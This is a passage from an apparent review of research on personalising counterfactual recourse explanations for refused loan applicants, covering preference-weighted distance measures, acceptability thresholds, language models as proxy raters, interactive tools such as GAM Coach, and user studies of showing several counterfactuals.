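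Participants differed in their overall willingness and in how much distance affected it. Tominaga and colleagues conclude that future formulas should adapt to the individual. Their analysis can't show how, because it used only each plan's total distance and ignored which features the plan changed.

### A contest between two formulas

To study the features themselves, Choudhury and colleagues invented 100,000 loan applications with five features (income, credit score, loan amount, education and type of employer) and trained a decision tree to approve or refuse them. For each refused application, a program found up to 15 similar versions that the tree would approve.

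The researchers compared ordinary proximity with a weighted version:

WeightedProx(x, x′) = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Rangeᵢ

This is the earlier proximity formula with a weight, wᵢ, for the difficulty of changing feature i. If all the weights are equal, it ranks suggestions exactly as proximity does.

In the pilot, 20 crowd workers each saw 20 refused applications, with two suggestions for each, and chose the suggestion they found more acceptable. The researchers set the weights for weighted proximity themselves, based on how hard they thought each feature was to change, and used the same weights for everyone. Participants chose the suggestion with the lower weighted proximity only 36% of the time, and the one with the lower ordinary proximity about 64% of the time. They chose the suggestion that did better on sparsity about 69% of the time.

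The paper's abstract presents the 64% as the share of cases in which people's preferences matched proximity, and describes it as a sign of the measure's limits. But the researchers had included only pairs on which the two formulas disagreed. For the car buyer, such a pair might be a $10,000 raise and a $10,000 smaller loan, because the raise has the lower proximity but the smaller loan ranks first if income is weighted heavily enough. A $10,000 raise and a $20,000 raise would never be paired, because every sensible formula ranks the smaller raise first. The pilot left out all these easier cases, in which proximity presumably does well.

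The 64% is better understood as a relative result, showing that people preferred ordinary proximity to a version weighted by the researchers' guesses about difficulty. Participants' comments suggest why. One person said they would rather move from a private employer to the government than borrow less, but the weights implied the opposite. Weights based on designers' intuition can apparently make a formula worse than one with no weights.

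### Weights learned from each person's choices

The main study replaced the researchers' guesses with weights for each participant. Choudhury's group recruited 43 people in the United States, mostly through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and 41 of them completed two one-hour video interviews.

In the first session, participants imagined being refused credit in 25 cases and chose between two suggestions for each. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights with the Bradley–Terry model, following Rawal and Lakkaraju, who had tested this approach only in simulations. In the second session, each participant saw 15 new cases. In each case, one suggestion had the lower ordinary proximity, and the other had the lower weighted proximity, calculated with that person's weights.

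Participants chose the suggestion that suited their personal weights 80.2% of the time. Of the 41 participants, 31 did so in at least 70% of cases, and only two did so in fewer than half. When everyone was given the same weights, taken from the pilot's rankings, most participants' choices matched those weights only 40% to 60% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

This is the best evidence so far that a short series of choices can reveal something stable about a person's costs. The weights from one session predicted choices in another, so they did not just fit the answers they were based on. The method also worked with 25 comparisons per person, fewer than the 30 to 70 recommended for HARE, although there was less to learn with only five features.

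The study does not show how much of the improvement came from personalizing the weights. The first session tested the shared weights, and the second tested the personal ones on different cases. Most people may find it easier to borrow less than to earn a degree, in which case a good set of shared weights could have done nearly as well. The researchers could have checked this by predicting each participant's second-session choices from the average weights of the other 40. If those average weights had also scored close to 80%, lenders could rely on one good survey of applicants instead of questioning each one.

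The calculation of the weights also has a gap. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, a person's five Bradley–Terry strengths always average zero. Since costs are the negatives of strengths, some costs must be negative, as if a larger change were easier than a smaller one. Choudhury and colleagues say they rescaled the costs to add up to 1, but costs that sum to zero can't be rescaled this way without another step, which the paper does not give. Different ways of fixing the problem would produce different weights. The Bradley–Terry estimates also depend only on which features changed, but the formula multiplies them by the size of each change. The 80.2% figure suggests that the weights were still good enough, at least for choices like those in the study.

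### Limits on what people will accept

In the pilot, some participants chose a suggestion only because the other required something absurd. Choudhury's group suspected that people have acceptability thresholds, which are the largest changes they will accept in each feature, and that they reject any suggestion that exceeds one, whatever its other merits. The group tested this in nine more cases in the second session.

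The interviewer first offered the participant a choice between two suggestions, such as increasing their income from $5,000 to $5,500 or reducing the loan from $10,000 to $9,000. If the participant preferred the higher income, the interviewer kept the loan suggestion the same and raised the required income to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on, until the participant switched to the smaller loan or rejected both. The last income they had accepted was their approximate threshold. If they switched, the interviewer then reduced the loan step by step to find their threshold for the loan.

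Participants gave practical reasons for stopping. One would not accept any suggestion that required a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. The first limit is a fixed score, while the second depends on the person's current income. A system that asks people for their limits should probably allow both kinds.

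People's limits differed, and people could explain them. This is more useful to know than that they have limits, since almost anyone will refuse if an interviewer keeps raising the demand. The starting offer and the size of the steps may also have influenced where people stopped. The researchers suggest that real applicants could state their limits, which a system could then treat as hard constraints. For the car buyer, who earns $40,000, a 20% limit on raises would rule out the $10,000 raise but allow an $8,000 one. This is more flexible than marking income as a feature she can't change.

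The second session also tested whether people prefer round numbers. In ten cases, one suggestion contained a precise figure, such as an income of $5,257.29, and the other a rounded one, such as $5,500. Participants chose the rounded version 50.6% of the time. One participant said they "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

Rounding made some suggestions more demanding and others less so. If both were equally common, a person who always picked the easier number would have chosen the rounded one about half the time, whether or not they liked round numbers. The result suggests that roundness matters less than size, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer a round number if the effort were the same. With about 410 choices, the study could also have missed a preference of a few percentage points.

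### The two-stage model

Choudhury and colleagues call their model of how people choose AWP (Acceptability and Weighted Proximity). In this model, a person first discards any suggestion that exceeds one of their thresholds, then chooses the remaining suggestion with the lowest weighted proximity.

Of the car buyer's three suggestions, a formula with weights alone recommends borrowing $10,000 less if income and credit score are five times as hard for her to change as the loan amount. The combined change is a close second. But if she can't find a suitable car more than $5,000 below her original price, AWP rules out the smaller loan and recommends the combined change, which requires her to borrow only $2,000 less. A formula with weights alone could give the same result only by treating borrowing less as hard for her, which would also lead to bad advice about small reductions in the loan.

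The paper reports that AWP predicts people's choices with 84.4% accuracy. This figure comes from the interviews about thresholds, which covered 369 cases (nine per participant). The researchers excluded cases in which the participant found at most one suggestion acceptable, because these left no choice for the weights to predict. In the 32 cases where both suggestions were acceptable, participants chose the one with the lower weighted proximity 27 times.

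With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers had also designed the model after seeing how these same participants behaved, and they acknowledge that it may be overfitted. The weights came from the earlier session, though, so the main risk is in how the researchers chose the model and which cases to count. The test also doesn't assess the first stage, because it includes only cases in which both suggestions had passed. In effect, it repeats the test behind the 80.2% on a much smaller sample.

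Elsewhere, the paper says that AWP improves alignment with user preferences by 34% over measures such as proximity. This appears to be 84.4% divided by the pilot's 63%. The ratio has no clear meaning, because the two figures come from different people making different choices, and the pilot used only pairs on which two formulas disagreed.

The cases that the researchers set aside may be more important than those they counted. In 337 of 369 cases (91%), participants found at most one of the two suggestions acceptable. If real applicants are similar, a lender will usually help them more by learning what they would refuse than by learning how they rank the options they would accept. This finding also changes how to read the 80.2%. In those 15 cases, participants had to choose one of two suggestions, and some of their choices may have been between two things they would never do.

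### Language models as raters

A person can make twenty-five comparisons in a paid interview, but few lenders could ask every applicant to make that many. In 2026, Eoin Kenny of JPMorgan led two studies of whether language models could provide some of the answers instead.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, compared popular cost functions from a computational and a human perspective. They proposed four metrics to check whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance measure. They also had language models act as human labellers and instructed them on what a good cost should reflect. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when the language models supplied additional labels.

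That result is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model's complete reliance on comparisons between features. A profile with 16 features, like the one in the Japanese study, contains 120 pairs. A language model can make thousands of these comparisons cheaply, but without information about the applicant, it can only estimate what is hard for people in general. Its answers can replace the researchers' guesses that failed in Choudhury's pilot, and are perhaps much better, but they can't replace the choices that each participant made in the first interview.

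Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, examined language models as stand-ins for participants in studies of explanations. They adapted five published experiments and ran them on 14 models. For four of these, they compared the models' ranking of the experimental conditions with the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

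| What the original study measured | Conditions ranked | Average correlation across 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| How likely people were to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| How well people learned to predict blood alcohol results | 3 | 0.71 |
| How accurately people classified cases with AI advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| How much people improved a diabetes model | 3 | 0.57 |

These correlations are encouraging but limited evidence, because three conditions can be ranked in only six ways. A model that ranked them at random would match the human ranking exactly one time in six and would reach a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The film study is more convincing because it had six conditions, and 13 of the 14 models did clearly better than chance.

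The fifth experiment adapted Tominaga's. The original materials were not available, so the researchers used a German credit dataset and generated 200 plans for 39 refused applicants. They asked each of 14 language models to answer as the applicant and rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to carry out the plan. All 14 models tended to give higher ratings to plans with smaller total changes. The correlations ranged from 0.15 for OpenAI's o4-mini to 0.76 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averaged 0.51.

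Those numbers measure agreement with a distance formula, not with people, because no humans rated the same 200 plans. The paper acknowledges this but still averages them with the other four results in each model's overall score. A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that a model rates plans more like people do. Tominaga's participants became less willing as plans grew from small to moderate, but further increases in size made little difference. A language model that lowered its rating steadily as distance increased would get a higher correlation while behaving less like them. The tasks also differed in important ways. In the German data, the plans could include borrowing less, and every plan actually reversed the decision.

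The language models' written reasons provide a little more evidence. Kenny and colleagues sorted 13 published comments from Tominaga's participants into eight themes and looked for the same themes in 420 of the models' answers. For 10 of the 14 models, answers that described a plan as easy to carry out clearly tended to come with higher willingness, and for 11 models, answers that described the effort as disproportionate came with lower willingness. Evidence was weaker for the more surprising human reaction, that a tiny change can't be the real reason for a refusal, and met the researchers' checks for only four models.

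The paper also explains that a language model whose ratings are wrong will still rank two explanations correctly as long as its two errors differ by less than the gap between the human averages. Suppose people would give the car buyer's smaller loan an average of 4.5 and the raise an average of 4.0. If a model rates both one point too high, the order is still right. If it rates the raise one point too high but the smaller loan only 0.2 too high, the raise gets 5.0 and the smaller loan 4.7, so the order is wrong. In line with this, the models reproduced large human differences more reliably than small ones, with a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons.

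This is a problem when choosing between explanations. Designers can easily see that a plan with one change will be more popular than a plan with eleven, but they need help with close calls such as the raise and the smaller loan, where the models are least reliable. Close averages may also hide strong disagreement, with half the applicants firmly preferring one option and half the other. Asking a language model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but the researchers point out that this variation may not match the differences between people. They recommend using language models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

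### How much personal weights add

Proximity and sparsity are most useful for flagging suggestions that require too much change. A plan that requires ten changes will put most people off, and the rating study supports setting a firm upper limit on distance, as Tominaga's group proposes. Below that limit, two suggestions with similar total distances can require completely different kinds of effort, and the distance formula does little to predict which one a person would choose.

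The choice study gives a rough idea of how much personal weights could improve on this. When proximity and a participant's own weights predicted different choices, proximity was right about 20% of the time and the weights about 80%. When the predictions are the same, using the weights makes no difference. The overall gain is therefore 60 percentage points multiplied by the share of choices on which the predictions differ. If they differ on 30% of the choices that applicants face, using the weights would raise accuracy by 18 percentage points, and if they differ on 10%, by 6 points. Choudhury and colleagues don't report how often the predictions differed before they selected the cases, so the true gain is unknown.

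Even on the selected cases, the weights were wrong about a fifth of the time. Some of those errors must come from people's inconsistency, but the number is unknown because nobody in the study answered the same question twice. In an earlier check by Yadav and colleagues, human annotators who judged advice on behalf of simulated users agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that people can be fairly consistent once their preferences are fixed. The annotators considered only 60% of the advice from the better method, COLS, to be reasonable, compared with 33% for Actionable Recourse, so even the better of two suggestions may not be good enough to act on.

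Choudhury's participants also had an easier task than real applicants. Every case involved the same five features, and nothing else could affect the imaginary applicant unless the participant brought it in from their own life. A weight on income can represent a parent's reluctance to work more hours, but it can't show the lender that the reason is childcare, or that the problem will disappear when school starts in September. The 41 participants often gave such reasons aloud when the interviewer asked why they had stopped at a particular limit, but the Bradley–Terry model used only their choices.

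## Interactive systems in which real people state their preferences

Several research groups have built systems that let users directly describe their circumstances and how hard a change would be for them. Users do this by setting a limit on a feature, rating difficulty or typing a sentence to a chatbot, and the system then changes its explanation to fit. People mostly like these systems, but it is harder to tell whether this is because the explanations fit better, since interactive versions usually also give people more to look at.

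### GAM Coach: difficulty ratings, ranges and new plans

Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, introduced a web tool of the same name for refused loan applicants. It first shows five plans made with default settings. The applicant can then state three kinds of preference:

- how hard each feature is to change, from "very easy" to "impossible"
- the range of values she would accept for a feature, such as a loan of at least $12,000
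- the largest number of features that a plan may change, which is four by default.

She presses a button and gets five new plans that follow these settings. She can also drag a slider to see how a different income, for example, would affect the model's score.

GAM Coach can respond within seconds because it works with a simple kind of model. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and approves the loan if the total is high enough. GAM Coach divides each feature's values into bins, then looks for the set of moves to new bins that reaches the required total with the smallest penalty. If the user sets an acceptable range for a feature, the tool excludes the bins outside it. A difficulty rating multiplies the penalty for changing a feature by 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". A rating of "impossible"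 rules the feature out.

When the car buyer's three suggestions are scored by proximity, with lower scores ranked higher, the combined change scores 0.08, the raise 0.10 and the smaller loan 0.20. If she marks the loan amount "very easy", the smaller loan falls to 0.02 and the combined change to 0.044, so the smaller loan moves from last place to first. Marking it takes her a few seconds, whereas Choudhury's group needed 25 comparisons to estimate each person's weights. But she can't choose what "very easy" means, because the designers decided that it divides the score for that change by ten.

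The researchers recruited 50 American crowd workers and analysed the 41 who correctly answered at least four of eight questions about the tool. Each participant picked a rejected loan applicant from LendingClub's data, optionally edited the details, and used the tool as that person until they found a plan that satisfied them. The researchers logged every action and collected ratings afterwards, but had no comparison group.

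Most participants moved well away from the default settings. Participants saved 63 plans, of which 49 reflected at least one difficulty rating and 44 at least one acceptable range. Twelve people lowered the maximum number of features, seven of them to one. Participants also disagreed sharply about the loan amount. Nineteen saved plans reflected a rating for it, which was "very easy" in six and "impossible" in nine. No single weight could suit both groups. The choice study left open whether good shared weights would do nearly as well as personal ones, and this result suggests that they would not, at least for the loan amount. However, some of the disagreement may have arisen because participants were playing imaginary applicants with different loans.

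The median participant went through three rounds, or about 15 plans, and participants took under nine minutes on average to find a satisfactory one. They spent part of that time learning what the settings did. Of the people who rated a feature's difficulty, 28% immediately changed the rating, mostly from "easy" to "very easy" or from "hard" to "very hard". Of those who set an acceptable range, 88% immediately changed it.

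Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer personalised plans, because 33 participants chose plans that followed their stated preferences and only eight chose default ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a typical participant saw five default plans and ten later ones. Someone choosing at random would pick a later plan two-thirds of the time, compared with the 80% of participants who did. Participants had also just watched a tutorial about the settings, which probably encouraged them to change the settings, and some asked for new plans only to see more alternatives. A second group that could request new plans without changing any settings would have shown how much the preferences added.

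The reasons people gave are more informative. They chose plans that felt within their control, required little change, or were good for them anyway. One person preferred to use less of their available credit because that would be worthwhile with or without the loan, a kind of benefit that Barocas and colleagues said a lender could not see. Another read the tool's definition of credit utilisation and still wasn't sure what it was. GAM Coach lets users specify how hard changes would be and what their circumstances are, but it has no setting for what they know.

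Trying out values may also help people discover their preferences. In the study, 32 participants used the sliders to test hypothetical values, although the task did not require it. They then set a preference for about half of the features they had tested, compared with 14% of those they had not. This pattern fits the idea that people form some preferences only when they see the options, but participants may instead have tested the features they already cared about.

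Seven participants said they got advice that made no sense to them, such as borrowing $13 more to get approved. Showing people more of a model also shows them more of its flaws, which is useful if they want to contest a decision but confusing if they only want a loan.

### Limits are easier to state than weights

*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) includes a comparison that GAM Coach lacked. The researchers built a loan-advice system in which users could set limits, by locking a feature or giving an acceptable range, and weights for how hard each feature is to change. In Budde and colleagues' terms, locking a feature is a hard constraint, while ranges and weights are both soft constraints.

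Thirty people from the researchers' institution, 26 of them men, tried four versions of the system in random order: with limits, with weights, with both and with neither. They used each version twice, each time playing a different refused applicant, and could make their own assumptions about that applicant's life. The system used DiCE to produce up to three plans per round, for at most five rounds.

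People who had either kind of setting found the plans more feasible and satisfying, and the system more useful, than people who had none. They also found the task more mentally demanding. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing more plans, because people without settings apparently got a single set while the others averaged more than two. The survey asked participants to rate a plan only if they had found a useful one, so the plan ratings exclude everyone who did not.

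The three versions with settings are easier to compare with one another:

| What people could set | Attempts that produced a useful plan | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Limits only | 91.7% | 2.25 |
| Weights only | 90.0% | 2.28 |
| Both | 95.0% | 2.12 |

Each percentage is based on 60 attempts, so the best and worst versions differ by only three successes. People's ratings of the plans did not clearly differ either. However, using limits was associated with less frustration, while using weights was associated with more effort and mental demand. When people had both settings, they used weights less often and chose smaller weights.

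In interviews, 23 of the 30 participants questioned how the weights affected the advice. One had given some features a weight of 10 and still received plans that changed them. Weights are not designed to forbid changes, but that is hard to guess from the screen. Limits had a visible effect, and one participant compared setting them to telling a banker how far you could go. But 11 participants liked weights because they didn't have to work out exact limits.

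If a lender can ask only one kind of question, it should probably ask about limits. This is consistent with the choice study, in which people usually found at most one of two suggestions acceptable.

The study also found that people value repeated rounds for more than getting the advice right. In the interviews, 25 participants said interaction was important, and 14 would want it no matter how well the system personalised its first suggestions. One explained that even with a plan they could follow, they would wonder whether a better one existed. Others would skip the interaction if the first plans were good enough or the system showed every option. Eight people thought having both kinds of settings was unnecessary, often because it gave them more to think about. Each round could take up to 90 seconds and the researchers stopped people after five rounds, so the results do not show how long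 real applicants would continue.

### Guided questions or free exploration

GAM Coach lets users choose which features to comment on. In *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) instead tried an interface that guides users through one plan at a time. The user rates each plan from "terrible" to "great", says how achievable each suggested change is, and accepts the plan or asks for another. The system uses a method inspired by PEAR to update its estimate of the user's costs from these answers. The comparison interface, modelled on GAM Coach, can show several plans and lets users set limits on any feature, but does not learn their costs.

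Twelve students used both interfaces, playing an invented loan applicant each time. They rated each interface on six scales, such as how easy, efficient and exciting it was. None of the differences was statistically significant. In their comments, students tended to find the guided interface quicker and the exploratory one more exciting, because it offered more plans and more control. Some also found the exploratory one confusing because of its long list of features. The students liked the freedom to experiment, but the researchers reported that they never did anything elaborate with it.

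The paper also suggests that spending longer on the guided interface made people like it more and that spending longer on the exploratory one made them like it less, but the evidence is weak. One printed correlation is 2.6, which must be an error because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Only one of the others, a correlation of 0.73 between time spent and how easy the guided interface seemed, is larger than chance would often produce with 12 people.

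*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, a preprint of the same work, points out that the interfaces differ in their underlying algorithms as well as in their style, so even a clear preference for one would have been hard to interpret. The study also can't show whether PEAR's success with simulated users carries over to real ones. The students played invented people, so they had no preferences of their own for the system to learn, and nobody measured how well the final plans fitted. The guided interface also asked for ratings of one plan, whereas PEAR learns from choices between plans.

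### Choosing which parts of the model's reasoning to show

People who use an AI's advice to make their own decisions instead want to see the parts of the model's reasoning that help them judge whether it is right. *Selective Explanations* (Lai et al., 2023) tested whether human input could pick out those parts.

Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 85% of the time. The AI labelled each review and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label, a form of feature attribution. Such highlights often include words like "this" and "to", which seem irrelevant to a human reader. In the selective version, a small program predicted which highlighted words a person would consider irrelevant and turned them grey, so that readers could still see all the words the AI had highlighted.

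The first experiment had 118 crowd workers in three groups of about 40. One group saw the ordinary highlights. The other two first gave input on ten sample reviews, one by picking out important words and the other by agreeing or disagreeing with the AI's highlights. The program used each person's answers to personalise their explanations. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the AI had got wrong.

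The personalised explanations did not significantly affect accuracy or over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong). If anything, people who had picked out their own words did slightly worse. They had named only 11 different words on average, compared with 52 for those who reacted to the AI's highlights, and most of their words were positive. Because the program had so little to learn from, it sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best". People are apparently better at correcting an explanation than at describing the one they want from scratch, which favours systems that show an explanation before asking for preferences.

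Both personalised groups considered the AI more useful and felt that they understood it better, but they also found the task more mentally demanding.

The second experiment, with 161 new participants, removed the personal input. The program learned instead from the majority view of the people who had reacted to highlights in the first experiment, and everyone in the selective groups got the same version. Some participants judged randomly chosen reviews, with these results:

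| | Ordinary highlights | Selected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

(The middle row follows from the paper's other figures, because the AI was right on half of the reviews.) Nearly all the improvement came from people catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer rose from 36% to 44%, which may have helped people notice them.

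The benefit would be smaller in normal use. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 85% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. The result also depended on the choice of reviews. The panel's selection made no significant difference for other participants in the second experiment, who judged the 20 reviews from the first. The researchers think this fixed set, in which errors were concentrated in two reviews, hid the effect in both experiments. That is plausible, but if it is true, personal input has never been tested fairly on this task.

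In the first experiment by Lai and colleagues, people with personalised explanations considered the AI more useful and tended to work faster. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, where the input came from a panel. The researchers therefore attribute both effects to the act of giving input, which let people practise the task and feel in control, and not to the resulting explanations. The only effect found in both experiments was that people felt they understood the AI better.

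So the clearest gain in decisions came from explanations that were not personalised. This makes sense for film reviews, since most people agree about which words express an opinion. Unpersonalised explanations are less likely to work for recourse. Lai and colleagues distinguish between selecting explanations for relevance, surprise and changeability. Selecting for surprise might help an engineer find a fault, while a refused applicant needs explanations selected for changeability. They warn that what people can change may be highly personal, so a panel's answers may be little help. The split among GAM Coach's users over the loan amount supports this warning.

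### Telling a chatbot what is wrong with the advice

Settings cover only the needs a designer thought of, but in conversation a parent could say that childcare rules out extra shifts. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot that accepts such objections. It advises people on reducing their risk of heart disease, as estimated by a model trained on American health records. DiCE generates counterfactuals that change only things a patient can influence, and a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) turns them into step-by-step advice. If the user says a step is impractical, the chatbot looks for an alternative. It can also answer questions such as what would happen if the user drank less.

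The researchers recruited 34 people, mainly from online heart-disease groups and a Pilates studio. Fourteen had little or no experience with chatbots, and 20 had used them before. They acted as patients from the dataset and used the system to find the main reasons for a risk score, ways to reduce it, and the effect of a particular change. Between 82% and 94% completed each task. People with chatbot experience scored about 19% higher.

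These figures show that people could operate the system, but give little evidence about whether its advice fitted them. The participants were not the patients, everyone used the same chatbot, and no task measured whether the advice improved after an objection. Experienced users asked follow-up questions and sometimes tested the chatbot with irrelevant ones, while beginners often just thanked it. Only 29% of beginners used the charts that could have helped them check the advice, compared with 65% of experienced users, yet beginners trusted the chatbot about as much. A system that learns about needs through conversation will learn least from people who accept its first answer, even though they may be the ones who most need better advice.

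Other experiments do compare conversation with an alternative. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise took tests before and after either talking about an explanation or reading about it. The paper reports that its conversational system can improve their understanding, acceptance and trust. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of charts and figures. Conversation led to better understanding and more trust. But both groups relied too much on the AI, and a more fluent conversational interface run by language models made this worse. The paper suggests that people relied too much on the AI because both kinds of explanation made them overestimate how well they understood it.

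When people in such experiments learn more, it is often unclear whether this is because they can ask their own questions or because the answers contain information the dashboard lacks. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) came close to separating these two explanations in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They asked 42 professionals to predict bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately flawed model. Everyone saw the same charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could also ask a language-model assistant questions, while the other had a written list of questions and answers on the topics the assistant was designed to cover. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made new predictions without either kind of help.

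Both groups predicted more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with the model's 121. The researchers found no difference between the groups in their predictions, their understanding of the model or their ability to say where it went wrong. With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Participants also made only modest use of the help available, so the experiment was a weak test of what conversation can do for people who engage in it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) avoids the problem of low use by requiring people to ask at least five questions about each applicant before a test without the system. The drawback is that real users don't have to ask anything, and many of the beginners who used the heart-disease chatbot asked almost nothing.

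### More information or a better match?

After three rounds with GAM Coach, the car buyer may say that she understands the bank's model and likes the advice. This could be because the 15 plans fitted her better with each round. But anyone who looks at 15 plans and moves a few sliders will learn more about a model than someone who reads one letter, even if none of the plans suits them.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the research on interactive explanations does not separate the effect of interaction from the effect of extra information. For example, Cheng and co-authors found in 2019 that people understood a university admissions model better when they could adjust its explanation with sliders, but the sliders may also have given them more information. Other studies found that interaction made people more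 satisfied without improving their understanding.

The team, based mainly in Karlsruhe, designed an experiment to separate the effect of control from the effect of information. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour to work out how a model used five features labelled only with letters. All the students could choose among the same ten cases and generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group always got counterfactuals made with the same settings. For a second group, the settings changed at random each time. The third group used sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it, much as GAM Coach's users did.

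| Average score | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases selected plus sets generated) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with control over the settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but the two groups did not differ significantly in objective understanding or satisfaction. Control made the task more demanding and more frustrating, and students who had it felt less sure that they understood the algorithm.

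The groups did not see exactly the same information, because changing the settings produces more varied counterfactuals than leaving them alone. This difference favored the students with control, which makes their lack of progress more striking. The model was also simple enough for most students to do well, which left little room for improvement, and with about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

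The study with students is strong evidence against the idea that control is useful in itself, but it does not test whether matching explanations more closely to users' preferences helps. The students had no preferences to state with the sliders, because they had no reason to prefer changing feature B to changing feature C. The car buyer, however, has good reasons to prefer borrowing less to earning more. The sliders may well mean more work for loan applicants too, but applicants could benefit from stating their preferences.

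Testing that would require people with real preferences and a comparison group that sees just as many plans. A study could have everyone fill in GAM Coach's settings, then give half of them plans based on their own answers and the other half plans based on a stranger's. Both groups would give the same input and see equally varied plans, so if people whose own settings were used found more plans they could follow, the likely reason would be the match between the plans and their preferences. None of the studies of recourse tools described here included such a comparison group. The customization study came closest, but the people in it who could state their preferences also saw more plans.

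## Controlled experiments on showing several explanations

A set of explanations helps someone only if they understand it and then pick an option that suits them. The experiment that Laugel's group cited in favour of diverse explanations tested understanding. Three experiments with internship applications came closer to testing the choice, because participants had to act on advice that did not account for something important.

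### One counterfactual or 23

Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), reports an experiment in which 112 people in a Paris laboratory read about a refused loan. They were aged 19 to 39 and knew little about AI or finance. The loan applicant was a 26-year-old freelance graphic designer who wanted to furnish a flat.

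Bove trained a model on German credit records and used DiCE to generate 23 counterfactuals for Swann, each changing one or two features. One group saw a single counterfactual on a card. Another saw all 23 cards in a grid. The remaining participants saw the grid with aids for comparing the cards. The aids showed the old value crossed out beside the new one, gave a domain expert's rating of how feasible the change was, and let people filter the cards by type of change or keep only the most varied.

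With the cards in front of them, participants agreed or disagreed with statements about the explanation, or answered "I don't know". One statement was that the model would have predicted good solvency if the loan had been ten months shorter. Seven of the statements concerned a card that all three groups had. Participants then rated their satisfaction and answered two questions in their own words. The table covers the 109 people whose answers Bove analysed, about 36 per group:

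| | One counterfactual | 23 counterfactuals | 23 with comparison aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 7) | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Longer test of understanding (out of 14) | – | 9.78 | 9.66 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who said they were satisfied | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| People who felt they had received no explanation | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| People who explained the refusal with their own theories | 21 | 15 | 11 |
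| People who found the explanation complex | 9 | 17 | 17 |

People with 23 counterfactuals got almost one more answer right out of seven than people with a single card, and the difference was significant with or without the comparison aids. Guessing between "agree" and "disagree" would give an average of 3.5 right, so people with a single card did only a little better.

Since everyone had the card with the answers, the other 22 cards probably helped by showing people how to read a counterfactual. Many of those who saw only one card did not recognise it as an explanation. They relied on common sense instead, and one suggested that Swann should also open a savings account and find a stable job. The usual caution about extra information also applies, because 23 cards contain far more about the model than one.

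The satisfaction result is weaker. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, the published paper on the experiment, states in its abstract that several counterfactuals increased satisfaction as well as understanding. But the figures in the thesis show a significant increase in satisfaction only for the group with comparison aids. The thesis also gives the satisfaction scale as 1 to 6 in one place and "out of 5" in another. In their written answers, 65 of the 109 participants said they were dissatisfied.

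Neither measure shows whether people chose well. Participants did not have to pick a plan, and they all read about the same imaginary borrower, Swann, so they never had to consider which changes would be difficult or impossible for themselves. The longer test included the statement that it is easier to reduce the loan amount than to change jobs, and the scoring allowed only one correct answer. Reducing the loan may be easier for Swann, but not for a borrower who already has a better job offer and needs the full amount.

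### Signs of choice overload

Bove's participants showed some signs of choice overload. Almost twice as many people complained about complexity when they had 23 cards as when they had one. One participant said the cards were scattered across the interface and wanted them grouped by category. But people with 23 cards also understood the explanation better, so the clutter seems to have annoyed them more than it confused them. Clutter may do more harm when people have to choose one option.

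A more worrying problem is that eight people with the plain grid and seven with the comparison aids thought that changes from different cards belonged together, when any one card was enough. One of them concluded that Swann should borrow less, find a new position and wait ten years, although each suggestion came from a separate card. People who make this mistake read alternatives as requirements, so every extra option makes the loan seem harder to get. With a complex model, the combined changes might not even work. Stating clearly that any one card is enough might prevent some of these errors.

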